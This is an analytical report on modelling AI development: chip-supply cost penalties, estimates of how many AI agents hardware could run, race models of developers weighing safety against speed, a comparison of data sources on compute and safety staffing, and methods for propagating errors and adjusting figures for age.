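Here *r* is the yearly addition of chips as a share of the existing stock, *a* is the time it normally takes to expand supply, and *χ* (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. The default of two years for *a* comes from data on 635 chip-factory projects. The default of 4 for *χ* reflects a judgement that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital. With these values, adding chips equal to the existing stock in a year costs ten times the normal price. The multiple is 4.3 if *χ* is 3 and 24 if *χ* is 5.

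Industry data suggests that the default penalty is too high. Li found that the world's arithmetic capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year. With replacements for worn-out chips included, the formula implies that this growth should have cost about 15 times the normal price. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, but by far less. The market price of an H100 already reflected scarcity, so adding the full penalty to it probably counts some of the cost twice.

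### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents could run on new AI hardware. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert the memory into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once:

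**agents = memory shipped ÷ memory per chip × agents per chip**

An agent here means one session of a model running continuously. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The hardware supply is roughly the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from the hardware each agent needs, which is 11 to 58 times as much for the most capable models as for V4 Pro.

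An Artificial Analysis benchmark measures how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. In Nvidia's results with V4 Pro, reported by the trade site Wccftech, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an older H200 ran 1.4. If Epoch AI used a similar figure for the GB300, 1.9 billion agents implies about 33 million chips. With that many chips, the range for the most capable models is one to five agents per chip.

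Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly 2 billion agents as an upper bound for V4 Pro, assuming cheap models. This figure is easily misquoted as a forecast of how many frontier agents will exist.

Li and Bye also convert agents into workers. An agent running day and night works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so 33 million to 171 million agents provide the hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is more than the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but it assumes that all the hardware runs agents all the time. If only a fifth of it did, the agents would provide the hours of 28 million to 144 million employees, which could be fewer or more than the number of knowledge workers. These figures count only hours, and agents also differ from people in speed and quality of work.

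Li and Bye estimate annual revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion if 20% of the computing serves paying customers at current API prices. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. If a third of the computing served customers, which is close to the highest share that Anthropic's filing suggests for early 2026, the estimate would rise to between $4.3 trillion and $8.8 trillion.

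A reader, Duane McMullen, objected to using current API prices because prices had been falling by about half each quarter. If prices fell by 47% a quarter for five quarters, the $2.6 trillion would shrink to about $110 billion. But that rate is for a fixed level of capability, and the prices of the newest models have fallen much less, so the objection is stronger for agents running on cheap models than for those in the main estimate. Developers would also have to cut prices or leave chips idle if customers could not find enough useful work for the agents.

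### Races between developers

Some theoretical models of AI development assume that safety precautions put a developer at a disadvantage. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team that takes every precaution therefore gives up one unit of capability.

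Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that being careful slows a team down, but did not measure by how much. Their result depends on how large this slowdown is compared with the differences in capability between teams, because a team that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win.

For example, suppose there are two teams, and each considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster. If both know everyone's capabilities, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. More safety would give the other team a chance to win by taking no precautions. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose the largest possible lead divided by two, again up to a maximum of 1. The average chance of disaster is then:

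| Cost of full safety | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Half the largest possible lead | 0% | 42% |
| Equal to the largest possible lead | 50% | 67% |
| Twice the largest possible lead | 75% | 83% |

People usually defend invented parameters by saying that the model shows the direction of an effect, not its size. The risk in the table ranges from 0% to 83% depending on an assumption, so none of the percentages is a forecast. But in every row, the risk is higher when the teams know each other's capabilities. That result can help someone decide whether rivals should share information about their progress, even without knowing the true cost of safety.

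This defence fails when the direction depends on the parameter. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues model developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. Developers that skip precautions move *s* times as fast as careful ones but risk a disaster in which they lose everything they would have gained. When the race is short and the prize is large, developers as a group do better with precautions if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. Left alone, most of them take precautions only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between those levels, a rule that made everyone careful would help them all.

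| Extra speed from skipping safety | Group benefits from precautions above | Most developers take precautions above |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% risk | 68% risk |
| 20% | 17% risk | 72% risk |
| 50% | 33% risk | 78% risk |
| 100% | 50% risk | 83% risk |

At a 40% risk of disaster, regulation helps the developers if carelessness makes them 50% faster, but hurts them if it makes them twice as fast. A policymaker can't use this model to tell whether regulation would help or hurt developers without at least a rough estimate of the speed gain. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which could justify precautions at much lower risks.

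Industry data gives only partial measurements of how much safety work slows AI development. Without its two-week pause in reinforcement learning in 2026, OpenAI would have progressed about 4% faster that year, if the pause had stopped all progress and been the only delay. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, but the extra compute may not slow development at all. Some safety work speeds up commercial progress. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots more useful to customers.

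Counts of safety staff can't supply the missing parameter either, because a team of ten might delay a release by a day or by three months. Measuring it would require records of how long safety work delayed each model's release.

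## How the sources compare, and how their errors carry through a model

Most models of AI development use several of these figures at once, so modellers need to know how wrong each one could be and in which direction. The table gives each main source a factor-of-*k* interval, where a factor of 2 means a 90% range from half the figure to twice it. Factors marked "source" come from ranges the source published. Those marked "judgement" are rough estimates that take into account how much the source disclosed and how far other sources disagree with it.

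| Source | What it measures | Grade | Leaves out | Likely bias | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Final training run, amortised cost | Outside estimate | Experiments, staff, buildings | Too low for developing a model | 3.7 for GPUs, 5 for TPUs (source) |
| AI Index | Final training run, rental cost | Outside estimate | Experiments, staff | Too high if the developer owns its chips | 3 (judgement) |
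| DeepSeek's figure for V3 | Final training run, rental cost | Company statement | Experiments, salaries, data | Too low for developing a model | 1.5 (judgement) |
| Epoch AI on GPT-4.5 | Final training run, rental cost | Outside estimate | Experiments, staff | Too low for developing a model | 2.3 (source) |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI in 2024 | Research compute | Leak | Notes on the accounting | Unclear | 1.4 (judgement) |
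| OpenAI's accounts, from Zitron | Total costs | Audited, but leaked | Split between training and inference | None known | 1.05 (judgement) |
| Anthropic's filing | Whole compute bill | Audited up to 2025 | Split between training and inference | Too high for research alone | 1.05 (judgement) |
| Epoch AI on Anthropic | Whole compute bill | Leak | Notes on the accounting | 7% too low in 2025 | 1.2 (source) |
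| MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses | Research compute | Company statement | Hardware that Z.ai owns | Too low for Z.ai | 1.1 and 1.3 (judgement) |
| Leaks on OpenAI's inference | Inference bill | Leak | How OpenAI books the work | Unclear | 2 (judgement) |
| API list prices, divided by three | Cost of inference | Company statement | Discounts, true margin | Too high if not divided | 2.5 (judgement) |
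| DeepSeek's serving figures | Cost per token | Company statement | Servers not in use at night | Too low for a typical provider | 1.5 (judgement) |
| SemiAnalysis benchmarks, applied to a closed model | Cost per token | Outside estimate | Idle time, the model's real size | Too low without a correction | 5 (judgement) |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Energy of a median Gemini prompt | Company statement | Most of the effect of long prompts | Too low as an average | 1.2 (judgement) |
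| Olson on OpenAI | Safety staff, loosely defined | Outside estimate | A definition | Too high for alignment research | 3 (judgement) |
| McAleese | Full-time equivalents in the whole field | Outside estimate | Many university researchers | Too low | 2 (judgement) |
| System cards | Outside testers' time | Company statement | Most of the hours | Unclear | Up to 7 (judgement) |
| Job postings | Jobs a company wants to fill | Company statement | Current staff | Not usable as a headcount | – |

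Each factor applies only to the quantity in the second column. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is probably within a factor of 1.5 of the rental cost of V3's final training run, but it could be a tenth of the cost of the research compute behind the model.

The row for list prices divides by three because estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's gross margins mostly run from about 30% to 85%, so the cost is between 15% and 70% of what customers pay. The geometric mean of those two percentages is about a third of the price, and each end of the range is a factor of 2.2 away from it. Unknown discounts widen that factor to about 2.5.

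### What the sources have in common

Totals are more reliable than their breakdowns. Leaked figures for Anthropic's total compute bill in 2025 were only 7% too low, but its gross margin that year could have been 30% or 41%, depending on which part of the leaked split was right. Leaked totals are especially accurate once a period is over. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had told investors its second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. The figure in the later filing was $11.555 billion.

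Estimates of how many chips each company uses follow the same pattern. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 is uncertain by a factor of only 1.3, because OpenAI had disclosed its total power capacity. The range for Google DeepMind is 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.6 on either side of the geometric mean. Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips Google owns is much tighter, with a factor of about 1.2, but it had to guess DeepMind's share.

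Differences in definition usually cause larger errors than poor measurement. Anthropic's leaked compute bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of that year, 74% of OpenAI's own 1.9 gigawatts. Both percentages could be right. The bill reflects average use over the year, while the capacity figure is for a single date, and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may cost less than Nvidia's. Estimates of Anthropic's computing relative to OpenAI's can therefore differ by a factor of 1.8 without any measurement error.

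Figures also go out of date within months. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. Commitments can change even faster. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing put its commitment to Google's cloud at $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion a week later.

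### Where they differ

Outsiders can check training costs against physical evidence, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the power it draws. The cost of a finished run is fixed, so an estimate for GPT-4 goes out of date only if someone uses it as the cost of a new model.

Of the two main methods for estimating inference costs, list prices usually give a figure that is too high, and benchmarks on busy, well-tuned hardware usually give one that is too low. A modeller who has both can treat them as rough upper and lower limits, as long as both figures cover the same mix of tokens and the seller isn't selling at a loss.

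Safety headcounts cannot be checked against a physical quantity. Two people can carefully count the safety staff at the same company and differ by a factor of ten because they define safety staff differently, and neither can prove the other's definition wrong.

### Combining independent errors

When a model multiplies or divides several inputs whose errors are independent, the factor for the result is

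**ln *k* = √[(ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + …]**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the factors for the inputs. The rule works because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and independent errors have variances that add (variance is a standard measure of spread). It assumes that each input is about as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it.

Suppose a modeller wants to know how large a company's safety payroll is compared with its spending on compute. These inputs are illustrative:

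| Input | Value | Factor | (ln *k*)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 200 people | 3 | 1.207 | 88% |
| Cost per person | $1 million a year | 1.5 | 0.164 | 12% |
| Compute spending | $10 billion a year | 1.05 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Payroll ÷ compute | 2% | 3.2 | 1.374 | 100% |

The payroll is $200 million, or 2% of compute spending. Adding the squares of the natural logarithms of the three error factors and taking the square root gives 1.17, which corresponds to a factor of 3.2, so the interval runs from about 0.6% to 6.5%. Multiplying the three worst cases together would widen it to 0.4%–9.5%, but the chance that all three errors are that extreme and push the result upwards is only about one in 8,000.

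The rule agrees well with published simulations. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's computing by multiplying the number of chips Google owns, the share in operation and DeepMind's share of those. These inputs are uncertain by factors of 1.17, 1.26 and 1.45. The rule combines them into a factor of 1.59, the same as in Epoch AI's simulation. Cottier and colleagues put the uncertainty at a factor of 3 for chip-hours and 2 for the price of a GPU. Those two alone combine to 3.7, close to their simulated range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

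The rule doesn't work for sums or differences. Profit is a particular problem because it is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can cause a large percentage error in profit. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave Anthropic's forecasts for the second quarter of 2026 as revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The actual profit was $974 million, according to Rijo. The revenue forecast was 6% too low and the costs it implied were 2% too low, but the profit forecast was 43% too low.

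### Finding the input that matters most

Statisticians call this kind of breakdown sensitivity analysis. The online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* quotes the most widely used definition, the study of how uncertainty in a model's output "can be apportioned to different sources of uncertainty in the model input". The guide distinguishes local methods, which change an input slightly around one value, from global methods, which cover the whole range of values each input could take. The standard textbook, *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008), favours global methods.

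In the payroll example, a 1% change in headcount, pay or compute spending changes the result by about 1%, so a local method ranks all three as equally important. A global method ranks headcount above compute spending, because it takes into account that the headcount could be wrong by a factor of three and the compute spending by only 5%.

The share of variance is one global measure. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, from the documentation of a statistics program, describes it as the amount of variance in the output attributable to one input. The 88% for headcount is a share of the variance in the logarithm of the result. Without logarithms, headcount alone accounts for about 85% of the variance, and another 5% comes from errors in headcount and pay multiplying each other.

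Recalculating the interval with one input fixed is often easier to explain. If the modeller knew the headcount exactly, the factor would fall from 3.2 to 1.5, and the interval would narrow to 1.3–3.0%. Knowing the exact compute spending would leave the interval almost unchanged, so an audited compute bill helps little here, even though it is the best figure in the calculation.

### Errors that move together

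The rule can give an interval that is too narrow or too wide if the inputs' errors are linked. For two inputs, the corrected version is

**ln *k* = √[(ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² ± 2ρ × ln *k*₁ × ln *k*₂]**

The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. The sign of the correlation term is plus when the model multiplies the inputs and minus when it divides one by the other.

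Leaked figures put Anthropic's compute spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, a 2.7-fold increase. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 20% in each figure and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. The correlation is reasonable because both figures came from the same publication, so any oddity in what it counted as compute probably affected both years. The resulting interval for growth is 2.3- to 3.3-fold, compared with 2.1- to 3.5-fold if the errors were independent. The filed accounts later implied roughly threefold growth, which is within both intervals.

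When a model adds up similar costs, linked errors make the total more uncertain than independent errors would. Suppose ten training runs cost about the same, and each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 1.3. If all ten estimates use the same wrong price for a chip-hour, the errors don't cancel, and the total is still uncertain by a factor of 2. Denain and Wu avoid treating linked errors as independent. In each round of their simulation, they draw one utilisation and one price and apply them to every AI model, because they think both depend mainly on the market and the period.

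In the payroll example, headcount and pay are probably correlated too. A broader definition of safety staff includes people such as abuse investigators, who likely earn less than alignment researchers, so a higher headcount goes with lower average pay. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the factor from 3.2 to 2.6 and narrows the interval to 0.8–5.2%.

### Mistakes of definition

An interval describes uncertainty about one quantity, so it doesn't help a modeller who has chosen the wrong quantity. OpenAI has about 200 safety staff on a broad definition, but McAleese counted 15 people doing technical safety work. The payroll for 15 people is 0.15% of compute spending, a quarter of the original interval's lower bound.

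It makes more sense to calculate the result separately for each definition than to widen the interval until it includes both counts. The wider interval would need a factor of 13 for headcount, which would put the top of the range at about 2,700 people, more than half of OpenAI's reported workforce in March 2026.

Mixing up time periods is just as easy. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing a year's safety payroll of $200 million by that figure gives 2%, but a year of compute at that rate would be almost $40 billion, so the correct figure is about 0.5%. The result is wrong by a factor of about 4, compared with the factor of 3 for headcount, even though both inputs are correct.

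### Correcting for age

Even a perfect figure becomes wrong if the quantity grows between the date of the figure and the date in the model. The correction is

**value at the model's date = figure × (growth per year)^(years between the two dates)**

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, spending doubles in six months (4^0.5 = 2), so a six-month-old figure of $10 billion a year would be 50% too low, because spending would now be $20 billion a year. For OpenAI, whose compute spending was growing threefold a year, a figure of the same age would be 42% too low.

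The filed accounts show growth this fast. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose 3.8-fold, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026.

The correction is less reliable over shorter periods. Anthropic's quarterly bill was about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so fourfold annual growth would have brought it to $6.8 billion in the third. The actual bill was $9.9 billion, partly because short-term compute was expensive.

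Modellers should date a figure from the middle of the period it covers, not from its publication. Anthropic's audited bill of $7.33 billion for 2025 became public in autumn 2026, but it reflects average spending around the middle of 2025. A modeller who uses it for the end of 2026 needs to allow for 18 months of growth. If spending grows fourfold a year, it rises eightfold over those 18 months, to about $59 billion a year.

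The growth rate is also uncertain, and the resulting error increases with time. If the rate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, growth could be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 6-fold a year. This alone could put a projection off by a factor of 1.2 after six months and 2.25 after two years. An audited bill projected forward two years is then about as uncertain as a new estimate of a large training run's cost based on chip counts and rental prices.

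Staff numbers grow more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts growth at 2-fold a year for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. At those rates, a six-month-old total headcount would be too low by about 29% for OpenAI, 35% for Anthropic and 15% for DeepMind. Safety teams don't necessarily grow as fast as their companies.

A ratio can change after the modeller calculates it, even if both figures were current at the time. If the number of safety staff doubles each year while compute spending quadruples and pay per person stays the same, safety payroll falls from 2% of compute spending to 1% in a year.

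An old figure can also be too high. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a six-month-old cost is 3.6 times too high. Falling prices also make revenue growth an imperfect guide to growth in use. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

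### Rules for modellers

A figure used in a model should measure the same thing as the parameter it sets, and both parts of a ratio must cover the same activities. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending, or 12.2% after they removed the final runs of its Hailuo video models. They couldn't separate out Hailuo's experiments, which stayed in the total, so 12.2% is a lower bound for MiniMax's other models.

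Modellers should record the period each figure covers next to the figure, and adjust all the inputs to the same date before combining them. If the growth rate used for the adjustment is a guess, it needs its own range.

A model's inputs should be ranges instead of single numbers. If the model only multiplies its inputs together, the formula for combining factors is enough. A model with sums, thresholds or feedback needs a simulation with random inputs, like the one Cottier and colleagues ran. Inputs that share a cause, such as the price of a chip-hour, should share a random draw in each run of the simulation. Any 80% ranges need to be converted to 90% ranges before the two are combined.

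When sources define a figure differently, it is better to run the whole model under each definition and report the results side by side than to average the figures. For example, averaging OpenAI's two counts of safety staff gives about 108 people, which matches neither definition.

Finally, modellers should report which input determines the result, and which conclusions hold whatever its value. In the payroll example, safety pay is less than a tenth of compute spending even with the least favourable values for all three inputs. Whether it is above 1% depends on who counts as safety staff, and a more precise compute bill wouldn't settle that.
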